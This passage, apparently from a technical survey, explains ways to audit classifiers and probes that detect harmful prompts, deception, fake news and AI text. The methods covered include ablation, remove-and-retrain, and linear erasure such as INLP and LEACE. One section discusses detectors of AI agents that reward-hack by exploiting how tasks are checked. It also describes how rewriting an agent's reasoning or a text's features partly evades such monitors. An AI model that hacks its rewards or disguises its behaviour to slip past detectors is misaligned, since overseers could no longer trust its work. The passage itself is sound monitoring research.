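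In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test by replacing the premise with one from another example, which almost always makes the pair unrelated. A model that uses the premise should then change its answer. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 was less sensitive to the swap when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its test accuracy was higher.

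The TruthfulQA audit also includes a test of this kind. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models to tell true answers from false ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and full of negation. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%, with the lowest at 26.7%, and the other four scored between 58.8% and 63.4%. Although all nine were trained on the same answers, some relied on style much more than others.

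The reversed answers are sometimes contorted, which could have confused the classifiers even if they did not rely on style. But training the lowest-scoring classifier on the 476 filtered pairs raised its score to 45.0%, while training it on random subsets of the same size did not help. Its reliance on style must therefore explain at least part of its failure.

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added cues to real and fake news by having a language model rewrite it in two styles, for example with positive and negative sentiment. In the training data, real news always had one style and fake news the other. The test data reversed this pairing. A detector that ignored the style would keep its usual accuracy, one that guessed would get about 50%, and one that relied only on the style would get 0%.

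| Average accuracy on 16 datasets | Ordinary test | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on BERT | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Classifier on DeBERTa | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |

The trained classifiers relied almost entirely on the planted style. The prompted models barely changed, but they had never trained on the misleading pairs and were not much better than guessing to begin with.

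Wan and colleagues also checked whether rewriting had damaged the texts. With an ordinary random split, detectors did about as well on the rewritten texts as on the originals. The language model rewrote other texts as if the author were young or old, or male or female, but human judges could not tell those versions apart. The BERT classifier's accuracy stayed above 73% when those pairings were reversed, so the large drops came from cues that readers could recognize and not from rewriting in general.

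In this experiment the cue matched the label in every training example, which is rare in practice. Wan and colleagues also tested cues already present in the texts, by selecting articles so that sentiment matched the label in training but not in testing. On Pheme, a dataset of Twitter rumours, the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy fell to 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random selection of the same size. On another dataset it stayed at 100%. Because sentiment still matched the label in every training example, neither result shows how much a detector would rely on sentiment in the data as collected.

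### What a weak baseline leaves open

A baseline can score poorly because its list of features is too short. The six features from the TruthfulQA audit reach an AUROC of only 0.591 on SNLI hypotheses, although classifiers that use the words themselves have found plenty of shortcuts there. Other cues appear only when a classifier compares two parts of the input. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words from that premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, a pattern that no hypothesis-only baseline could detect.

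Choosing the list of surface features is especially hard for deception. Psychologists have proposed many linguistic signs of lying, including fewer words, fewer uses of "I" and more negative emotion. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested such signs on DeFaBel, three collections of persuasive arguments in German and English. They labelled an argument deceptive if its author did not believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. In the two later collections, each person argued once for a belief they held and once for its opposite, which helps separate the effects of lying from those of topic and personal style.

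No linguistic feature had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. In four older English datasets, some correlations were significant but weak, and their direction sometimes differed between datasets. For example, a standard word-list score for "authenticity" correlated with honesty in two datasets of opinions but with deception in a dataset of personal plans and another of free-standing statements. A list of cues drawn from one dataset could therefore omit the shortcuts in another, or include them with the wrong direction.

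Classifiers trained on all the features together were also close to chance on DeFaBel, as were fine-tuned language models. Yet both reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on one of the opinion datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that these classifiers rely on regularities of that dataset instead of general signs of deception. They caution that their null result may depend on the features they chose and on how they collected the arguments, whose writers had little at stake. A weak surface baseline is also less reassuring when the detector does no better, as on DeFaBel, because the text may contain too little evidence of deception for either to detect.

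A baseline with richer features may start to do the intended task, so its score may not reflect surface features alone. Namjoo and colleagues cite a small language model that picked the true answer in TruthfulQA 83% of the time without seeing the question. Some of that score may come from the style of the answers, but some may also come from factual knowledge in the model. An n-gram baseline for malicious prompts, which counts short runs of words, is similarly ambiguous because "bomb" can be both a shortcut and evidence of harm.

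## Removing words and passages from the input

To ablate text, an auditor first scores each word by how much the classifier's output depends on it. One common score is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when the word's numerical representation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word. Another score comes from occlusion, which means hiding one word at a time and recording how much the output changes. Occlusion takes a separate run for each word, but it measures the effect of actually removing the word. With long inputs, the auditor can hide whole sentences or passages instead.

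The auditor then deletes the highest-scoring words, or replaces them with a neutral marker, a few at a time. The ablation curve for a single input, called a deletion curve, plots the detector's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined it for images, along with the insertion curve, which starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly. Removing one word at a time is slow for long texts, so *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) divides the ranked tokens (words or pieces of words) into at most 20 groups. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at each step and records how often the prediction flips.

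The deletion and insertion curves can look different for the same detector. Suppose a detector gives a prompt a score of 0.9 if it contains "bomb" or "explosive" and 0.1 otherwise, and a ten-word prompt contains both. The deletion curve stays at 0.9 after the auditor removes one of the two words and drops to 0.1 after the auditor removes the other. The insertion curve rises to 0.9 as soon as the auditor restores either word. Deletion shows that neither word is necessary for the high score, and insertion shows that either one is sufficient. Hama and colleagues describe a similar disagreement for images and point out that both results are correct because the tests measure different things.

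Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the confidence a classifier loses when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the confidence it loses when only those words remain. In the example, "bomb" scores zero on both. The low comprehensiveness score alone would make the word look irrelevant, even though the classifier stays just as confident when "bomb" is the only word left.

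### Text with holes in it

A frozen detector usually wasn't trained on text with missing words, so its score may drop because the text is unusual rather than because the evidence is gone. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion partly for this reason, since a deletion curve starts near the original input. The later points on the curve are still far from that input.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers' network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way classified 63.53% correctly, so most of the information that the original network failed to use was still there.

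Text with missing words can also produce arbitrary scores. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word leaves just the mask marker, which never appeared in training, so the classifier's output depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Every word's measured importance then depends on that arbitrary output. Hase and colleagues argue that replacing the words is what causes a frozen model's drop, and so reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell the cause. They object instead that the size of the drop reflects more than what the model learned from its data.

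Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete text from the start. They add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses similar training and also checks whether each masked input still resembles the training data. Both methods make frozen curves easier to trust, but only for detectors whose training the auditor controls.

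### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR to distinguish accuracy lost because information was removed from accuracy lost because the altered images look unfamiliar to the network. They train a network, use it to rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance, and replace the top 10% in both sets with the average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time. They count a ranking as successful if removing its top pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random ones.

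Most of the rankings failed the test. On three image datasets, gradients and two other popular methods did no better than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Retrained linear models lost no accuracy until those 12 were gone, while the frozen model's accuracy fell quickly. Hooker and colleagues treat the frozen model's result as an error, but the way they generated the data suggests that this model did rely on the uninformative features, even though a retrained model could be just as accurate without them. All 16 features contain the same strong noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to cancel it out of the others.

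Redundant words can cause the opposite problem by keeping a refit curve high, as the copy of detector A's strongest cue did. Hooker and colleagues look for a sudden fall when the last redundant feature disappears. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) instead re-rank the remaining words after each round of retraining. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", "liked" should move to the top once they mask "great".

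In tests on eight datasets, re-ranking the words mattered most for long, repetitive texts. On hospital records averaging more than 2,000 tokens, the gradient ranking beat random removal only with re-ranking. No ranking method was best on every dataset. The largest drop usually came within the first 10% or 20% of tokens removed, which suggests that the methods find the most important words but rank the rest poorly.

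Masking can also leave cues behind. Madsen and colleagues replace words with a marker because this preserves the length of the text, but length can also be a shortcut. In HaluEval QA, where made-up answers are much longer than correct ones, a detector could do well by counting the markers. In SNLI, where one sentence is often enough to predict the label, a retrained model still got 71% right after Madsen and colleagues masked every word in the other sentence. An auditor should measure the score with everything masked rather than assume it is the same as from guessing.

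### When the mask reveals the label

Retraining adds the risk that the classifier will learn from the pattern of holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of images labelled by whether an object is on the left or right. Deleting the pixels that a good ranking puts first removes the object, but a retrained classifier can still infer the label from the position of the hole. To measure the problem, they trained a network on only the masks, which record where pixels are missing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

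They separate the leak from the remaining evidence with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

Here x′ is the altered input, C is the label and M is the mask. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A bar means "given". The left side limits how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the evidence in the remaining values, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the label, and the third is what the mask adds once the altered input is known. If it is easy to see which values were removed, the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

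Removing words can also reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues describe a ranking that removes "bad" only from negative reviews, so any remaining "bad" identifies a positive one. This can happen because researchers usually rank words by their importance for the correct label, so the label can influence which words they remove. On one synthetic task, a retrained model's performance rose slightly at 60% masking.

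Removing a cue from every text can leave another cue behind. In the "How to" dataset, replacing the opening with a marker would put the marker on every harmful prompt and no benign one, so a retrained detector would still score 100%. Deleting the opening is safer, although it leaves many harmful prompts starting with a bare verb, as in "make a bomb".

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the removed pixels hard to detect. They fill in each one with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. A good ranking method should do well whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first, so agreement between the two tests is one sign that the filling works. The two tests' rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01 with constant filling and 0.61 with the new filling. Tests with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and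 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which reduces the computing time to about 1% of ROAR's. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead trains a single model with masks that depend on neither the label nor the ranking method.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) raises a separate objection based on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a map of pixel importance without using the model or the data therefore cannot make the map more informative about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with the method of Rong and colleagues.

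In a small example from their proof, an input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. One map marks whichever flip is important to the model, while a processed version always marks the first. The processed map contains no information about the model, but it gets a better score because removing the first flip always removes the information that determines the label.

In photographs, blurring helps because it makes the removed area more compact. On bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when half were removed in a single random rectangle, because scattered missing pixels are easier to infer from their surroundings. Song and colleagues offer no complete fix, but recommend reporting how smooth the masks are alongside the scores. They tested only images, but readers can often guess a missing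 word from its neighbours too. An auditor who removes whole passages should therefore compare the effect with that of removing random passages of the same length, not scattered words.

This objection matters most when ROAR is used to judge rankings. If the question is how well a new detector could do without certain words, the new detector's accuracy measures this no matter how the auditor chose the words, provided that the gaps left by the removed words don't leak the label.

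### A sweep on two reward-hacking detectors

An AI agent hacks its reward when it gets credit for a task by exploiting how the task is checked, for instance by finding the expected answers in the test files. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tested two detectors of this behaviour on trajectories, which are records of an agent's messages, commands and results as it works on a command-line task. One detector is a linear probe on a small network that condenses each trajectory into 128 numbers. The other is a judge, the language model GPT-5.4 prompted to rate how suspicious a trajectory looks.

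They measured the importance of each action in a trajectory by removing it and recording the change in the probe's score:

Δ_i = s(trajectory) − s(trajectory without action i).

They then removed the k actions with the largest changes in either direction and ran both detectors again without retraining them. As a control, they removed k random actions. The test set contained 223 hacks and 219 legitimate trajectories.

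| Actions removed | Probe, most important | Probe, random | Judge, most important | Judge, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.933 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.934 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

The probe's AUROC drops by 0.049 after the first removal and changes little after that. One action per trajectory matters a great deal, but the probe can still separate most hacks from legitimate work using the rest. The drop looks larger at a fixed threshold. If the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of legitimate trajectories, the probe catches 91% of the hacks before the first removal and 64% after it. The AUROC may level off partly because some of the removed actions had made the trajectory look less like a hack.

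Belenky and colleagues conclude that the judge and the probe use the same signal, because removing actions that matter to the probe also worsens the judge's performance. The evidence for this is weak. The judge does only 0.005 worse than its random control after one removal, 0.019 worse after two, and no worse after five. With this many trajectories, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, and Belenky and colleagues report no spread across repeated random draws. The control also matches the number of actions removed but not their length, so the judge may do worse only because the important actions contain more text.

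The result is harder to interpret because all the hacks in the test set came from agents instructed to hack, while none of the legitimate trajectories did. Belenky and colleagues discarded trajectories that openly mentioned the instruction, but subtler traces may remain. The judge gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to agents that had the instruction but did not earn a reward by hacking, compared with 0.05 for agents without the instruction, so it may be responding to signs of the instruction. This is less of a concern for the probe, which had an AUROC of 0.947 on a larger test set whose negatives included 248 agents with the instruction.

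On that larger set, they also removed the agents' written reasoning and left only the task, commands and outputs. The frozen detector's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, while a new network trained without the reasoning reached 0.763. Part of the frozen detector's drop therefore came from its dependence on the reasoning, not from a lack of evidence in the remaining text. That text may also contain more evidence than the new network used. In the benchmark's own tests, language-model judges reached 0.917 without the reasoning, although those tests left out the negatives with instructions to hack.

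### Removing a feature by rewriting

A language model can rewrite a passage to remove a cue without leaving a gap in the text. Belenky and colleagues took 30 hacks that a probe had detected and had Claude Haiku rewrite the reasoning in neutral technical language, keeping the commands unchanged. The probe still flagged 23 of them, so suspicious wording explains only some of its detections.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested individual features of AI text detectors by rewriting documents. Their detectors are linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features, each with a short description such as "the word 'thorough'". For each feature active in a document, they gave a language model the description and asked it to remove only that feature. They then compared the average change in the detector's output with the feature's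 importance score, which measures the change expected from setting the feature to zero.

Six versions of the detector were tested on each of two datasets, one of academic peer reviews and the other of texts from many domains. For each dataset, the test started with 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents.

| Range across six detectors | Peer reviews | Mixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between importance and effect of rewriting | 0.69–0.81 | 0.36–0.62 |
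| Features whose effect had the expected direction | 89–99% | 60–81% |
| Average shift in the targeted feature | 0.41–0.74 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Average shift in other features | 0.07–0.19 | 0.12–0.27 |

The importance scores predict the effects of rewriting well for peer reviews and less well for mixed texts. The last two rows help explain why. In peer reviews, the rewrites mostly changed the feature they targeted, but in mixed texts they often changed others too. For one detector, the targeted feature shifted by 0.25 and the others by 0.22 on average, so a change in the detector's output is weak evidence about the effect of the targeted feature alone.

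A rewrite may also remove too much because the description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If the name always follows "Hello" in the data, the description may just be "Tom", and a language model following it would remove the name everywhere. In an informal test, they turned some descriptions into exact search patterns. About half matched the features they described almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

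When a language model rewrites a human review, the text becomes partly AI-written, so a good AI-text detector should give it a higher score whichever feature the rewrite targeted. An auditor can estimate this side effect by having the same model rewrite the review while keeping the feature, then comparing the detector's scores on the two rewrites. Measuring the other features, as Dugan and colleagues did, shows whether the edit changed them too. For a detector of harmful prompts, the auditor also needs to check that the rewritten prompt is still a request for the same harm, because the detector would be right not to flag a prompt that has become harmless.

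Dugan and colleagues also tried to remove all the features at once from 2,500 AI-written documents per dataset, using a language model to edit the text. When they simply asked the model to make the text sound more human, the detectors' verdict changed on at most 8.7% of the documents. When they gave it a list of the active features and repeated the process three times with an updated list, 60–100% of the verdicts changed. They take this as evidence that the lists cover most of what the detectors use. Some of the difference could come from the extra editing, since the simple request had only one round, but a single round with the feature list also worked better than the generic prompts.

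## Removing directions from a model's activations

Rewriting a prompt removes only cues that someone can put into words. With a probe, an auditor can instead remove a direction from the activations without knowing what it stands for. To remove a direction w from a list of activations h, the auditor subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

Researchers call this projecting out w. Afterwards w·h′ = 0 for every input, so a frozen probe with weights w immediately falls to chance, as detector B did. Because this drop is guaranteed, the refit curve is more informative.

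### Iterative nullspace projection

The usual way to draw that curve is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced for removing information such as gender from word representations. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every example.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and project out its direction too.
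4. Repeat until a new probe does no better on held-out data than always guessing the most common label.

In matrix form, each round multiplies the activations by P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. The nullspace in the name is the set of points where the probe's weights give zero, and P moves every point into it. If the label has more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector for each class, and one round removes the directions of all these vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the rounds never remove the same direction twice.

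Probe accuracy often changes little over the first rounds of removal, because other directions also carry information about the label. In Jiang's small networks, after one round of removal, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

The number of INLP rounds can be much larger than the number of cues. Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds on word representations, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling "male" from "female" words from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But they had chosen those words by their position along a single direction, the difference between the representations of "he" and "she", so INLP needed many rounds to erase a label that one direction was enough to define.

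### Removing the difference between class means

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose harmful prompts have average activations of (1, 1) and harmless ones (−1, −1), and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, the two activations vary independently and normally, with variances of 1 and 0.04. The best linear probe weights each activation by its mean on harmful prompts divided by its variance, so its direction is (1, 25). Its accuracy is Φ(√(1 + 25)) = Φ(5.1), so it makes fewer than one error per million prompts.

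After the auditor projects out (1, 25), only the position along (25, −1) remains. On that scale the classes average 24 and −24, with a standard deviation of 25.0, so a refitted probe is still Φ(0.96) = 83% accurate. The original probe gave the first activation very little weight because the second has so little noise, but the first activation alone is enough for 84% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction therefore left most of that evidence in place.

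Suppose the auditor instead projects out (1, 1), the direction from one class mean to the other. This leaves only the position along (1, −1), which has the same variance and a mean of zero in both classes. A probe refitted after this one projection is 50% accurate.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this second edit Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. In their version of the gender experiment, one projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. They point out that a support vector machine, the linear classifier in the original experiments, bases its direction mostly on the points near the boundary between the classes. INLP looked better on some tests of word similarity and gender stereotypes, but they got the same improvements by adding random projections after Mean Projection, so INLP's extra rounds had acted much like random edits.

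*LEACE* (2023) proves why the means matter. Suppose that every class has a nonzero probability and that the activations have a finite mean. A linear predictor has the form b + Wh. The theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any nonnegative loss that is convex in the prediction.
- Every class has the same mean activations.
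- Every activation has zero covariance with the label.

If all the class means are equal, a constant prediction can do at least as well as any linear predictor under a convex loss. This is because a linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, and a convex loss is, on average, at least as large as the loss at the average prediction. Conversely, if the means differ, a small change to the weights of the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression uses.

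With a binary label, all the covariance between activations and label lies along δ, the difference between the two class means, so removing that one direction eliminates that covariance. With k classes, at most k − 1 directions need to be removed.

The method that *LEACE* proposes, also called LEACE, finds the edit that meets the condition with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It requires the activations to have finite variance. If their covariance matrix Σ is invertible and their overall mean is μ, the binary case reduces to

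h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

A least-squares probe has direction Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE uses this direction to set how far each point moves, but moves the point along the mean difference. In the example, h′ = h − (1, 1)(h₁ + 25h₂)/26.

| Edit in the example | Directions removed | Accuracy of a refitted probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Over 99.9999% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 83% | 1.12 |
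| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 50% | 3.04 |
| Mean Projection | 1 | 50% | 2.52 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 2.08 |

The first round of INLP and the LEACE edit both move every point onto the line along (25, −1). INLP moves the points along (1, 25), which leaves the two class means apart, while LEACE moves them along (1, 1), which makes the means meet. INLP's second round does bring the means together, but only by removing everything that was left.

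### Why the number of rounds does not count cues

Multiplying the second activation by five loses no information, since dividing by five recovers the original. The class means become (1, 5) and (−1, −5), and both variances become 1. The best probe now points along (1, 5), which is also the direction between the means, and INLP finishes in one round instead of two.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Their label depends on one variable, S, and a second variable, N, is pure noise. If the activations are (S, N), INLP stops after one round. If they are (S + aN, N) for any nonzero a, INLP needs two rounds, although removing a single well-chosen direction would still suffice. They also tested a target that needs two directions in an eight-dimensional space. The count was two when they only rotated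 the space. When they stretched it, the count was eight in all 50 trials at each of four strengths, so the procedure had removed the entire space.

The exact result assumes unlimited data and that removal continues as long as any trace of the label remains. With finite data, a small trace may fall below the threshold for continuing. In a related experiment with 4,000 examples, removal still took one round when signal and noise were weakly mixed, but it took at least two rounds in all 20 runs at every stronger level of mixing.

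The number of directions INLP removes can also be lower than the number of cues. Detector B uses ten cues, but they are independent and equally noisy, so its single direction coincides with the difference in means and INLP stops after one round.

Jin and colleagues show that the count becomes stable if the procedure measures distances relative to the covariance of the original activations. But with a binary label and a least-squares probe, the first step of that version is the LEACE edit, so it always stops after one round, regardless of how many cues there are.

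Researchers still interpret the number of directions removed as the size of a subspace. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, used INLP on prompts with and without a persona, such as an assistant that answers in emoji. Turning the persona down worked more gradually in a Llama model than in a Qwen model, and they suggest that Llama may store the persona in a smaller subspace. The counts could also differ because the two models scale their activations differently. The subspaces may still be useful for steering, which depends on how the model responds and not on the count.

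### Erasing a property inside a running model

An INLP curve shows what information probes can extract, which may differ from what the model uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what the model uses in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT, ran the rest of the model on the edited activations, and measured how well it predicted words. They stopped INLP when a probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class.

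A second control, used alongside a random one, gives the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrains the layers after the erasure. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the drop in accuracy.

Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when they were visible in its input. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, required removing 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%. Removing random directions lowered it to 89.7%. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure.

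The result for syntactic dependencies, which describe how each word relates to another, is less convincing. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 12.3%. Giving the dependency labels back after INLP raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so the edit had also destroyed other useful information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with more targeted edits. Each random control in the table removes as many directions as the method beside it.

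| BERT's word accuracy after erasing | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than its random control, so the drop it caused is not evidence that BERT used them. The LEACE results suggest that BERT used all three, but the estimated effect of dependencies was about 7 percentage points instead of 85. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results with Mean Projection.

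The choice of method can also change which layer seems to matter most for a property. In another repetition of the part-of-speech test, *LEACE* reports that INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while the LEACE edit removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Refitting the probe after the edit

Many studies skip INLP and remove only the direction of one probe. Jiang gives an example of how the information can survive this. Suppose a network stores a binary fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, but in both cases y is still present after the edit. Projecting out the difference between the class means,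 which lies along (1, 1), would remove both copies.

Jiang found both patterns in four-layer networks. The bracket-tracking network, whose performance fell sharply, is closer to the first pattern. Another network tracked parity, which is whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd. For that network, the refitted probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 originally. On parity and a third task, combining permutations, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. By the usual reasoning, these small drops would mean that the networks made little use of what the probe had detected.

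Removing the whole set of INLP directions reversed that conclusion. Jiang measured the relative drop,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

The drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of five kinds of network and the same two tasks. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions caused a drop of at most 0.039.

Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its accuracy and Mamba-130M lost 0.89. Jiang had fine-tuned both pretrained models on the parity task. INLP often reached its limit of 256 directions before it had erased the label. New probes still averaged 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, compared with 50% for guessing, so erasing the label completely might have reduced the models' accuracy further. The results also varied widely between the four training runs of each model, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

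The random control becomes less useful when INLP removes most of a layer. In a Transformer that tracked brackets, removing 32 of 128 dimensions with INLP lowered performance by 0.83, while removing 32 at random lowered it by 0.04. With 100 removed, the drops were 0.93 for INLP and 0.59 for random removal. Jiang therefore compares networks with the same number of directions removed. One parity network was an exception to the general result. It performed as well as before, even though INLP had erased the label by removing 23 directions.

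Jiang studied what small sequence models use rather than what a detector uses, but the refit check also applies to detectors and requires only one more probe. If an auditor removes a direction that supposedly represents role-play and a deception probe keeps its score, the auditor should first check whether a new probe can still detect role-play.

### How probe training changes the curve

An INLP curve also depends on how strongly the auditor regularises the probes, which means penalising large weights. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) analysed least-squares probes along the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions. The weight on each component is

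covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. A component that has nothing to do with the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance can turn this into a large weight.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples with labels coded as 1 or −1. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically get a weight of about 1 or −1. A useful component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the label would get a weight of 0.5. With 100 irrelevant components, the useful component would make up only 0.25% of the squared length of the probe's direction, so projecting out that direction would remove almost none of the useful signal. The frozen probe would fall to chance, but a refitted probe would do nearly as well as before.

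As the penalty grows, the probe's direction turns towards the covariance with the target, which for a binary label is the difference between the class means. The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect on the first round of INLP.

| Penalty λ/n | Probe's direction | Probe's accuracy | Refitted accuracy after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 25) | Over 99.9999% | 83% |
| 1 | (1, 1.9) | 99.7% | 68% |
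| 10 | (1, 1.1) | 98.0% | 53% |

Projecting out the most accurate probe works worst. Two auditors could therefore get quite different INLP curves from the same activations by training their probes with different penalties, so they should report the penalty with the curve.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in the language model Llama-2-7B by training probes to predict people's birth years. In the model's activations, they replaced one person's position along the probe's direction with another's, then checked whether the predicted birth decade moved towards the second person's. With an unregularised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. With a regularised probe it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to change the model's prediction. They chose the regularisation penalty that worked best in this test, so the comparison somewhat favours regularisation. The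 variance along the unregularised direction was also much smaller, at 0.02 compared with 3.83.

Testing on new examples showed that the unregularised probe in Llama was unreliable, as its error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small Transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unregularised probe predicted new examples better than the regularised one, even though edits along the unregularised probe's direction had almost no effect on the network.

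The theory covers least-squares probes with continuous targets, whereas most probes for harm or deception use logistic regression. Jiang saw a related problem with logistic probes. Researchers often rescale each activation to a standard deviation of 1 before training, then divide the weights by the original standard deviations to convert them back. This increases the weights on activations that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba model on parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang recommends disregarding a single-direction test unless the activations' variance along the probe's direction is at least three times their variance along random ones.

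### What linear erasure leaves behind

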